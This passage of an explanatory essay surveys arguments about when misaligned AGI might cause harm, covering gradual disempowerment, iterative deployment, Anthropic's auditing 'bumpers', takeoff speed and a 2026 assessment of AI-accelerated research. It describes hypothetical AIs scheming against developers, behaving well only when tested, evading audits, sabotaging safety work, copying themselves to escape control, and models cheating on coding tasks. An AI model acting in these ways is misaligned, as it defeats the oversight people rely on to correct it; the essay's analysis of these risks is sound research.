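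He also put the chance that human-built systems take over at 50 per cent if nobody made any effort to avoid it. If the neglect continued indefinitely, he thought the chance of eventual takeover might be 80 or 90 per cent, assuming nothing else went wrong first. The difference suggests that he saw part of the danger as a state risk, one that builds up over time.

### A safe first AGI and a dangerous successor

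In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make a more general version of the point behind Christiano's 7 per cent. They mainly argue against the idea that a country should hurry to build AGI before its rivals do, partly because they think the catastrophic risks of AI are not "one-shot". The first AGI might not be misaligned badly enough to cause a catastrophe, while a more powerful system built later might be. Similarly, people might prevent the misuse of AGI for years and then fail because the technology, the institutions or the people in charge had changed.

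"AI 2027" shows how this could happen. Agent-2 is mostly aligned, apart from some flattery. Agent-3 is honest only where its training could check the answers, but it isn't plotting against anyone. Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3, but much heavier training on long, difficult tasks gradually distorts its aims until it is willing to scheme against its developer, OpenBrain. When OpenBrain announces in July 2027 that it has achieved AGI, it releases a smaller version of Agent-3. Three years later, a system three generations on from Agent-3 kills nearly everyone.

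If this is right, a system might cause a disaster within a week of its own deployment but ten years after the first AGI. People who had predicted early harm and people who had predicted late harm could both cite that disaster as evidence. For people deciding whether to deploy a model, the interval that matters starts with that model's deployment.

A safe first AGI would still be very valuable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that aligned AGI might help with the other dangers they list, including preventive war and a gradual transfer of power to AI. But they don't think alignment alone would remove those dangers, because none of them requires a misaligned system.

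### Losing control without a revolt

The best-known account of a takeover without a rebellion comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because of voting, strikes and consumer choice, but more because of something less visible, which is that these institutions have never been able to run without people. In the United States, pay for work has made up around 60 per cent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because many strangers find it worth their while to grow, ship and brew it, and the customer has money to pay them because somebody needs the customer's work.

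AI could weaken this arrangement even if every system did what its user asked. If AI systems became better and cheaper than people at most jobs, including management, a company that required human approval for each decision would be slower than its competitors and lose business to them. Workers and employers would stop investing in skills they expected AI to replace, which would make replacement easier. As wages shrank, people would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

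The early stages might feel like success. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues include, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Anyone watching wages for a warning would not see one until quite late.

Governments would also lose some of their reasons to serve the public. They now need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, and historians have linked this need to the spread of schooling and political rights. States funded by oil need their citizens less and tend to be less accountable to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state that taxes AI companies to resemble an oil state. Even a dictator today has to worry about an uprising and needs soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders. Automated security forces would not refuse, and they might detect an uprising before it began.

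The argument also applies to culture. An ideology that ruined the communities that held it used to disappear with those communities, which limited the harm it could do. If AIs wrote, spread and consumed most of the world's ideas, an ideology could flourish while its effects on people kept getting worse.

One institution might not be able to fix the problems in the others. For example, a government could make up for people's lost economic power by taxing AI companies and sharing out the money, but people would then lose political power because they would depend for their income on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies that profited from automation would also have more money to lobby against any limits.

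Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways this could end. People might stay rich but have little say in what happens. Or they might lose even the means to live, because AI-run businesses could outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. They could then die without any AI having set out to kill them. Strictly, this is not harm from a misaligned AGI, since each system could be following its instructions. It still matters for timing, because a society that had drifted this far would be easy for a misaligned system to exploit.

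Christiano had described a similar decline in 2019. He argued that machine learning is best at pursuing goals people can measure, such as profit or the number of reported crimes, and that these increasingly differ from what people want. A police force might reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints. People would notice and correct some of these problems, until the system became too complicated for them to understand. He thought there might never be a moment when most people agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer for a while. He called this decline "going out with a whimper" and thought it could lead to a "bang" of correlated failure.

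The decline could be gradual and still be fast, since the mechanism does not determine how long it would take. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 saw a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AGI in a way that led to extinction. He placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. This is one person's very pessimistic judgement, but on these dates many people alive today would see the whole process.

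### Decisive and accumulative risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh draws a related distinction between decisive and accumulative existential risk. A decisive catastrophe is a single abrupt event, such as a superintelligence seizing control. In an accumulative one, many smaller harms weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which the smaller harms include manipulation by AI assistants, cyberattacks, surveillance, loss of trust and economic disruption.

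Kasirzadeh's scenario is gradual, like that of Kulveit and colleagues, but it ends in a crash, which theirs doesn't need. Its hazard rate starts low and rises as society becomes more fragile, so several quiet years would be poor evidence of safety. They might only mean that no large shock had come yet. The collapse also resembles Christiano's correlated failure, but it doesn't require any AI system to seek influence.

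Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that both gradual accounts include only feedback loops that make matters worse, and leave out most of what people would do in response. He thinks many people who lost their work or their say in public life would organise, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811 and 1812. He sees early signs of this in the 2023 screenwriters' strike, hunger strikes and attempts to poison training data. The workers at risk this time are often highly skilled, which may make them better organisers. He also doubts that the process would be the same everywhere. The European Union has strong labour protections, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control of the economy, so AI might spread at different speeds and with different results.

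This is a good objection to treating the decline as automatic, but a less convincing reason to expect it to stop. Jedlička notes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and he expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to form a powerful bloc on the other side. Kulveit and colleagues expect automated security forces to make revolt harder. On differences between countries, they reply that those that held back might lose economic and military ground to those that did not. How much ground they would lose is unclear, and a region that kept people in charge could be valuable even if it grew more slowly.

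Jedlička's argument also implies that serious harm could begin before AI is capable of causing it directly, if people fight over AI because of what they expect it to do. He calls such a break in social life a "social singularity". The conflict might prevent a slow loss of control, or it might be the shock that sets off a collapse.

### An early choice with a late result

Harm that arrives late can still result from an early decision, as Kokotajlo's point of no return implies. In "AI 2027", by the time anyone outside could see that the committee's vote had been a mistake, nobody could undo it. Bostrom wrote about slow decline in 2002, in a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, that a catastrophe might take a long time to unfold while near-term choices settled whether it would happen.

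A choice about an ordinary technology can become hard to reverse without anyone intending it. Jedlička's example is the width of railway tracks, which the British Parliament settled with the Gauge Act of 1846. Once companies have laid track and built trains to fit, changing the width is very expensive, even if another width would be better. He expects some early decisions about AI to last in the same way, including how developers train their models and whether they release the weights. The problem could be worse with AI than with railways, because one generation of models may help train the next and pass on its faults.

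But how much a single deployment decision matters depends on the kind of late harm. If the danger comes from a particular misaligned system that waits, the decision to deploy it could matter enormously, even if nobody suffers for years. No single deployment matters much if the danger comes from thousands of companies and governments each handing over a little more work, and a developer that held back its model might only lose customers to a rival. *Gradual Disempowerment* therefore favors measures that apply to everyone, such as international coordination and rules that require human oversight of critical decisions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise argues that managing gradual loss of control depends largely on what happens after deployment, including how society integrates AI and whether people can still meet their basic needs.

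### Many chances to change course, or growing dependence

The obvious objection is that a slow disaster gives people time to notice the problem, argue about it, pass laws, and try again if the laws don't work. Democracies have corrected many slow problems this way. Karnofsky is fairly hopeful himself, and writes in *Success without dignity* that there is a nontrivial chance of avoiding takeover even if efforts to prevent it hardly grow.

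The usual reply is that dependence on AI grows in the meantime, which makes later attempts to undo it harder. A hospital that has used AI for a year can go back to its old methods, but after fifteen years it may have no staff who remember them. Christiano adds that success with small problems could leave people unprepared for large ones. If they catch every minor failure early, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to pay for stronger protection.

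People would also increasingly need AI to defend themselves against AI. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has objected to "AI 2027" by arguing that defensive technology could blunt an attack. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* replies that, in the scenario, the same AIs that were planning the attack would be responsible for the defences, and could build them badly or not at all. This reply is persuasive if all the best systems are on the same side, but it would be much weaker if there were many independent AI systems, some of them trustworthy.

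The chance of regaining control depends heavily on how quickly correction gets harder. Suppose, as an invented example, that people make one serious attempt a year and each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success. Over ten years, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. Now suppose that growing dependence halves the chance every year, from 30 per cent to 15, then 7.5, and so on. The chance of success over ten years drops to about 49 per cent. Nearly all of that comes from the first three attempts, and another forty years of attempts would add almost nothing.

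Nobody knows which of these cases is closer to the truth. Dependence does not always grow steadily, and a frightening incident could make people much more willing to accept the disruption of turning back. Kulveit and colleagues believe people can still intervene, and suggest measuring the problem while it is small. Governments could track, for instance, how many major corporate decisions AI systems make or how much money the systems spend without supervision. Those figures would show how far the handover had gone, but testing whether people could still reverse it would require trying to run an important service without AI.

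## The view that slow adoption leaves time to correct mistakes

Dependence on AI makes mistakes hard to reverse, but the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect that dependence to take decades to develop. They explain their view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect very large effects. They also accept that AI may keep gaining abilities indefinitely. But they don't think new abilities turn quickly into power over the world, and they expect people to find and fix most faults along the way.

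### From a new model to a reorganised workplace

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan divided the path from a discovery to its effects into four stages. First, researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then turn it into products, such as agents that write and test code. People try the products and gradually learn to use them well. Finally, organisations restructure around the technology, with changes to jobs, training and sometimes laws. Narayanan thinks this last stage takes decades and has hardly begun even in software engineering, where people adopted AI early.

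His favourite precedent is the electrification of factories. Owners first swapped the steam engine for an electric motor, left everything else as it was, and gained little. They took about forty years to work out that electricity can go wherever a machine needs it, so they could lay out the whole building as a production line. They then had to hire, train and manage workers differently.

Progress is slowest where mistakes could do serious harm. Self-driving cars improve through a feedback loop in which better driving brings in better data, much as a Go program improves by playing against itself. But the process took more than two decades because developers couldn't let unsafe cars learn freely on the roads. A tool can also do well in tests and then fail in use. Epic, which sells software to hospitals, built a model to predict sepsis, and one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already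 prescribed antibiotics. In real wards, that information came too late to be useful, and the model missed two thirds of cases. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such experiences and regulation to keep adoption slow wherever a mistake could do serious damage.

### What the adoption figures show

A company can put a new model in front of hundreds of millions of people overnight, but many of them may rarely use it. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, yet it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose one on any given day.

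The economic statistics for 2026 fit this picture so far. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepts the economic half of the argument, noting that growth was about average in May, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and pay were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation.

Narayanan thinks one reason is that AI has become more capable much faster than it has become reliable. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about 24 months. They counted an agent as reliable if it gave consistent results, coped with small changes, detected its own failures and failed in ways people could repair. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that scores 70 per cent might succeed every time on 70 per cent of tasks, and so be useful for those,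 or it might fail unpredictably on any task.

This is good evidence about the economy as a whole, but a national average can be low even when a few places use AI very heavily. The most important of these are the AI companies, whose staff can build a tool, adopt it and change how they work within weeks, without waiting for customers to reorganise. Anthropic, with its thousands of research agents, is already very different from the average employer. If a misaligned system did its damage from inside such a company, slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would not delay it.

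In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even an AI that improved its own design could not remove the obstacles outside the laboratory. A new medicine, for instance, would still need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years. This delay is a good reason to doubt that AI will cure cancer overnight, but an AI trying to cause harm would not need a regulator's approval.

They also doubt that AI can yet take over research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and others gave leading agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but, in the judgement of the papers' original authors, made no substantial progress on the questions. Two papers are a small sample, and the result may not hold for later models. The guide concedes in a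 footnote that its thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan make measuring this possibility a priority of their new research organisation, but they still expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI affects society.

### Why power might come later than ability

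The safety half of the argument depends on distinguishing capability from power, which is the ability to change one's surroundings. People who fear superintelligence mostly assume that a capable enough system will gain power, so they try to give it good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining much power. Engineers already know many ways to do this, such as giving a program access only to what its task requires, installing circuit breakers that halt it when something looks wrong, and making its actions reversible.

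Organisations also tend to hand over authority in stages. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible, and it runs red lights and steals the paperclips. Its owner would switch it off, and nobody would put the same system in charge of a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor think commercial pressure mostly favours caution too. Waymo, the most cautious of four self-driving car companies they compare, became the leader in safety, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They admit that social media went differently, partly because it is hard to trace a social harm back to a product. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission, since armed forces may have the strongest reasons to hurry and the most dangerous equipment to put under AI control.

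The robot example is convincing for clumsy misalignment, but a system that understood what its owner wanted to see would pay for the paperclips, pass every later test, and gain more authority with each success. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception "a mere engineering problem". Developers can look inside a system, use other AIs to catch it lying, and protect whatever it might attack. These are real advantages, but the first two are harder to rely on when a model can tell that it is being tested.

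Slow adoption also doesn't protect against a system that takes power without waiting to be given it. Kapoor and Narayanan note in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that human criminals can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. An AI that had escaped its developer's control could skip it too. Barrett recalls in *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (2026) that swarms of OpenAI's agents hacked into another company's systems in July 2026. Against attackers, Kapoor and Narayanan rely on resilience. For example, they want governments to pay for AI-assisted security testing at schools, hospitals and power grids, and to tighten checks on orders of synthetic DNA. They don't expect this to happen by itself, and they criticise the American government for having done little so far.

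The low adoption figures are reassuring about a revolt by systems that run the economy and about gradual disempowerment, because both require society to depend on AI first. They have little bearing on an attack by a system that needs only computers, money and a few human helpers. Even for the slower disasters, *AI as Normal Technology* may give too much weight to the early years. One critic, in *AI is not normal technology*, agrees that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this puts AI in the same class as earlier technologies.

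### Releasing AI in steps

OpenAI's version of the argument is that developers and society can learn from early use. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), its chief executive, Sam Altman, defended iterative deployment, which means releasing successively stronger systems. On this view, each release exposes faults while the system is too weak to do much damage, and the developer can fix them before the next release. The public also learns what AI is like, and governments have time to write rules. Altman wanted to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios, which are close to what Yudkowsky calls critical tries.

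OpenAI explained its reasoning further in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). In 2019 it held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. It now thinks such caution about a weak system would make sense if AGI were going to arrive in one leap, because developers could prepare only by practising for that moment. If AGI is one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, they can prepare for each system by learning from the one before. OpenAI adds that as the stakes rise, it may have to restrict some systems to trusted users or controlled settings.

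The main advantage of wide release is that it exposes rare faults. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of every 100,000. A test of 1,000 conversations would have about a 1 per cent chance of including at least one case, whereas a million conversations with the public would produce about ten. In April 2025 OpenAI's tests failed to stop an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, but users complained at once and the company began withdrawing it within days.

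Correcting mistakes during slow adoption works if small failures resemble large ones. A model that flatters people about their business plans might well flatter a minister about a war, so fixing the first problem could help with the second. But Yudkowsky's objection to tests on weak systems also applies to ordinary use. A million conversations about recipes and spreadsheets would give a model no real chance to take power, so they wouldn't show what it would do with one, yet people would still grow more confident in it. Ordinary use does have one advantage over tests, since a model that behaves well only when tested may misbehave when it thinks nobody is checking, which could expose the problem.

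The case for iterative deployment also depends on each step being small. A step's size is determined by how much more the new system can do, so a developer that released a model every four months might take larger and larger steps without changing its schedule. Customers may also still be discovering the faults of one model while the developer is already using its successor to do research.

This argument is in some tension with Narayanan and Kapoor's. If organisations need decades to absorb a technology, a few months between releases might be long enough for people to notice problems but far too short for society to adapt to them. The two arguments are most compatible if developers are willing to wait when adaptation falls behind, but competition gives them a reason not to.

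### Anthropic's bumpers

Some developers plan to find and fix misalignment before most people use the system. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) describes one such plan. The developer trains a model to be helpful and honest, then audits it in many largely independent ways, such as examining its internal workings and trying to provoke it into misbehaving. If the developer finds a warning sign, it looks for the cause, returns to an earlier point in training, makes a change and tries again. Once a model passes, the developer deploys it internally and to customers, but keeps monitoring it and retrains it if problems appear. In an example from Anthropic's own work, tests on partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 found the model cheating on coding tasks, and changes to the training partly solved the problem.

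The plan doesn't require a deep understanding of alignment. It depends on the loop ending after fairly few rounds, and on a model that passes being very likely to be aligned. Anthropic thinks a model of roughly human ability would struggle to evade half a dozen good methods at once. Such a model would have to keep its intentions out of both its written reasoning and its internal representations, and distinguish every real opportunity from the many fake ones.

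Anthropic admits that repeating the same tests may select for a model that can beat them. An invented example shows how much this risk depends on the difficulty of alignment. Suppose each attempt at training has a 20 per cent chance of producing an aligned model and a 1 per cent chance of producing a misaligned one that fools every test, and that the tests catch the rest. The model that finally passes then has about a 5 per cent chance of being misaligned. If the chance of producing an aligned model is only 1 per cent and the chance of producing one that fools the tests stays the same, that figure rises to 50 per cent. The developer would not know these probabilities but could count the failures. On average, a model would pass after about five attempts in the easy case and fifty in the hard one, so a pass on the fiftieth attempt should worry the developer much more than a pass on the fifth.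 The example leaves out what the developer learns between attempts, which would reduce the risk, and any tendency of retraining to teach evasion, which would increase it.

Anthropic also expects the approach's two main assumptions to start failing once AI is well above human level at reasoning, when it might get around the tests in ways no person would think of. Anthropic hopes that by then aligned early AGIs will be doing much of the safety research. This makes the first AGIs especially important, since a misaligned one could sabotage the work meant to control its successors.

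### A world of many opposing systems

*Alignment report reviewer questions* (Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2021), a review of Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, argues that a misaligned AI that got past its developer would still have to deal with everyone else. Aschenbrenner sees human society as a collection of badly behaved agents that keep one another in check. His example is China, which has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military. He considers it misaligned and probably power-seeking, but says its rivals restrain it. A dangerous AI would likewise emerge in a world already full of other advanced systems, including programs that specialise in cyberdefence and military AIs built to fight one another.

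People could also use force. Aschenbrenner suggests that if an AI started causing widespread damage, the United States could send its navy to intercept shipments of computer chips and fire missiles at data centres. He expects governments to be cautious, given that some suspended a Covid vaccine during the pandemic over extremely rare side effects.

Aschenbrenner concludes that disaster needs one of two unusual conditions. Either a single system suddenly jumps far ahead of everyone ("foom"), or many systems deceive people for years and then fail together. In the second case, the AIs would have to behave well in testing and throughout long use, even as rival countries put them in charge of opposing armies. He finds this particularly hard to believe, because there would be so many chances for one of them to slip up or defect.

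In his reply to the review, Carlsmith says he doesn't think the AIs would need to conspire. If nobody had worked out how to align advanced systems, every developer would be building misaligned ones. Rivalry among the AIs might not help people either. Humans compete fiercely with one another, and chimpanzees are still at their mercy. Getting one misaligned AI to fight another on people's behalf is also hard, because the defender would need more resources and freedom to win and might use them for itself. He also expects AIs to take some of their power without permission. An AI that copied itself onto the internet and quietly made money might become another problem that the world never solves.

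They also compared probabilities. Each row below assumes that the rows above it are true.

| Claim about the period to 2070 | Carlsmith | Aschenbrenner |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands how power works | 65% | 25% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 80% |
| Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 40% |
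| Misaligned systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 20% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% |
| **All six** | **about 5%** | **about 0.5%** |

Aschenbrenner accepted Carlsmith's probability of a trillion-dollar failure, so he expected no less trouble from misaligned AI once people could build it. But Carlsmith's numbers imply a 38 per cent chance of existential catastrophe after such a failure, while Aschenbrenner's imply 10 per cent. About half of that difference, in proportional terms, comes from Aschenbrenner's greater confidence that people would correct the problem. The rest comes from his view that any AIs people allowed to take over would probably be only slightly misaligned, or might even have better values than humans.

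The argument from many systems is strongest when AI improves slowly and people have trustworthy systems of their own. Carlsmith agrees that in a slower transition, humans and misaligned AIs would probably bargain and form alliances with each other, and he takes some comfort from that. But he considers this a temporary fix, because people would fall behind if AI kept improving and they still couldn't align it. Aschenbrenner later came to expect much faster progress. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he called AGI by 2027 strikingly plausible and thought automated research might then compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. By his own 2021 reasoning, such a jump is one of two conditions under which correction could fail.

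### A study of people who disagree

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with very different views of AI risk to find out why they disagreed. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The concerned participants were experts on AI and related subjects, while most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Over eight weeks, they exchanged arguments, made forecasts and tried to identify developments before 2030 that would change their minds.

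The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. The groups were much closer on a question about the next thousand years. The concerned group put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being at 40 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 30 per cent.

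These answers suggest that the dispute was more about when AI would do severe harm than about whether it ever would. But the longer-term question also covers outcomes well short of extinction, so some sceptics may have expected AI to eventually make life miserable while still doubting that it would destroy humanity. Still, the groups' starting points bear on timing. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the concerned group had in mind how often the arrival of a more capable species has driven less capable ones extinct.

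After eight weeks of discussion, neither group had moved much towards the other. One of the most useful questions they found was whether evaluators would conclude before 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer to the groups' best questions would narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points between them by only about one point on average.

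## How fast AI would improve after the first AGI

Suppose a model gives a clear sign of misalignment, and three more years of progress at the usual rate would produce a system nobody could stop. If the first AGI made AI research ten times faster, people would have less than four months to respond instead of three years.

Disagreements about when a misaligned AGI would do harm are therefore often disagreements about how fast AI would improve. The quick disaster Yudkowsky describes depends on fast improvement, while the slower one Karnofsky describes depends on gradual improvement, as does OpenAI's hope of learning from each release.

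"Pace" can refer to progress in the laboratory or to change in the world. A misaligned system that took power without waiting for wide adoption would need only the laboratory progress, which most people would not notice.

### What counts as a fast takeoff

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes to days. The research group AI Impacts notes that it is often unclear what would count as a takeoff. In 2018 Christiano suggested a test that economists could apply, in which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles.

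A slow takeoff in this sense would still be fast by ordinary standards. To double in four years, the world economy would have to grow by about 19 per cent a year. It now grows by about 3 per cent a year, which doubles it in roughly 23 years. Christiano calls the takeoff slow because weaker AI would have transformed the world before the strongest systems arrived.

Past economic growth mostly suggests that takeoff would be slow. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled without having first doubled over a period four times as long. It found one such doubling between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC.

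*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out a weakness of the test, which is that output can jump even when AI improves smoothly. Suppose the part of the economy driven by AI starts at 0.1 per cent of the total and grows fivefold every year, while everything else stays the same size. World output rises by only 12 per cent in the first three years, then more than doubles in the fifth. The test would count this as a fast takeoff, although the AI part grew at a constant rate.

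A report for Open Philanthropy instead measures takeoff by how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to automate all of them. A takeoff could be fast by this measure even if most employers had hardly started using the new systems.

The dispute goes back to a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought one project might pull far ahead of the rest of the world once its AI could work on the problem "redesign your own cognitive algorithms" (quoted by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert in *Lossy self-improvement*, 2026). Hanson expected something more like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people improved many technologies over decades and each invention helped with the next. Today's AI industry fits neither picture well. The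 leading models need more computing power than a small team could afford, but far fewer organisations build them than took part in the Industrial Revolution.

### The feedback loop in AI research

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the idea of a runaway loop to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965, Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better one, and the result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". His argument leaves out how hard each improvement would be to find. If every step were much harder than the last, progress could slow down even as the machines got better.

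*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a note from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI could improve its own software, the technology of computer chips, or the production of chips. Better software needs no new factories, so the software loop could run much faster than the other two, and most of the debate is about it.

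The strength of the software loop depends on the returns to research effort, usually written *r*. Each time the total effort ever put into AI software doubles, the software's efficiency doubles *r* times. Each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much AI work.

Suppose that AIs do all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. When the software doubles in efficiency, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, so it takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long. Doublings therefore get faster if *r* is above 1 and slower if it is below 1. If *r* is 2, for example, the work grows by a factor of about 1.4 while the workforce doubles, so the next doubling takes about 71 per cent as long. If *r* is 0.5, the work grows fourfold and the next doubling takes twice as long.

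The table shows how long five doublings would take if the first took a year.

| r | Months for each doubling | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 | 31 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5, 7.6 | 4 years |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 2.8 years |

These figures assume that twice as many researchers get twice as much done, which is generous because some tasks can't start until others finish. The figures also leave out any limit on how efficient software can become.

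Progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1, but how long it takes depends at least as much on the starting speed. If automation cut the first doubling from twelve months to one, all five doublings would take under three months at *r* = 2 and five months at *r* = 1. At *r* = 0.5 they would take about two and a half years, even though progress would be slowing throughout. A few years of very fast progress are therefore possible without an intelligence explosion.

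### Forethought's estimates and the main objections

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, examined how much past research effort had improved AI algorithms. They concluded that if AI automated this research, the resulting feedback loop could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even without more chips.

A follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), puts *r* at about 1.2 when AI takes over the research, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.6. That range includes both explosive progress and progress that fades. Davidson and Houlden combined it with guesses about the initial speed-up from automation and how far software is from its limits. They estimated about a 60 per cent chance that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one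 year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into the same period. They call this an intermediate view and say the results depend heavily on guesswork.

The most serious objection is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* considers a model in which computing power accounts for about two thirds of the input to research and labour for one third. If labour doubles while computing power stays the same, total input rises by only about 26 per cent. This cuts the effective value of *r* to a third. Forethought's central estimate would drop from 1.2 to 0.4, and even an *r* of 2 would fall below 1.

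The model may exaggerate the bottleneck, because more efficient software also lets many experiments run on less computing power. Developers will probably have more chips too. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has been doubling every nine months. But a loop that needs more chips can run only as fast as factories and power stations allow. The piece on experiments recommends testing directly how much limited computing power slows research, for example by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing their progress.

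Experiments also take time. Training a leading model from scratch takes months, and faster thinking doesn't shorten a training run that has already begun. Eth and Davidson accept that this could slow the loop, but they think developers could work around it by, for instance, improving an existing model or choosing shorter training runs, with some loss of quality.

Another objection is that some improvements pay off only at larger scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a technique that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one 4 times as efficient. If past progress came largely from such techniques, that progress would overstate what AI could achieve with a fixed number of chips. Davidson thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their algorithmic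 progress every few months, and the scale of training changes little in between. He is guessing how they measure it, and asks them to publish the data.

### Anthropic's research speed in 2026

Until recently, nearly all of this was theory. The best direct evidence comes from METR's investigation inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks reviewing data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

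This estimate measures progress in a laboratory, based mainly on how well models do on tasks with clear answers. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times if models from other companies are included. METR also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, partly to avoid helping other developers go faster. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and was about to sell shares to the public.

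A jump in test scores can have more ordinary causes than a feedback loop. When Anthropic's models improved sharply earlier in the year, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the company might have caught up with its rivals, or used an unusually large training run that brought forward later gains. He did not think a feedback loop was responsible. METR's team is confident that faster growth in training compute, one of the best alternative explanations, does not account for the acceleration it measured.

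If AI really has doubled the pace, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why:

1. A model's overall capability depends on both its software and the computing power used to train it. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
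2. Software research needs experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, research output grows with the square root of labour. Labour would have to increase four- to ninefold.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the original amount.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold. Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to living through ten days for every day that passes outside the office. She thinks the gains could compound, and that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

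The same arithmetic partly supports the sceptics. If researchers have to become ten times as productive to double the pace of progress, diminishing returns and the need for experiments already offset most of the gain. The pace after that depends on whether better models keep increasing research labour faster than the problems get harder.

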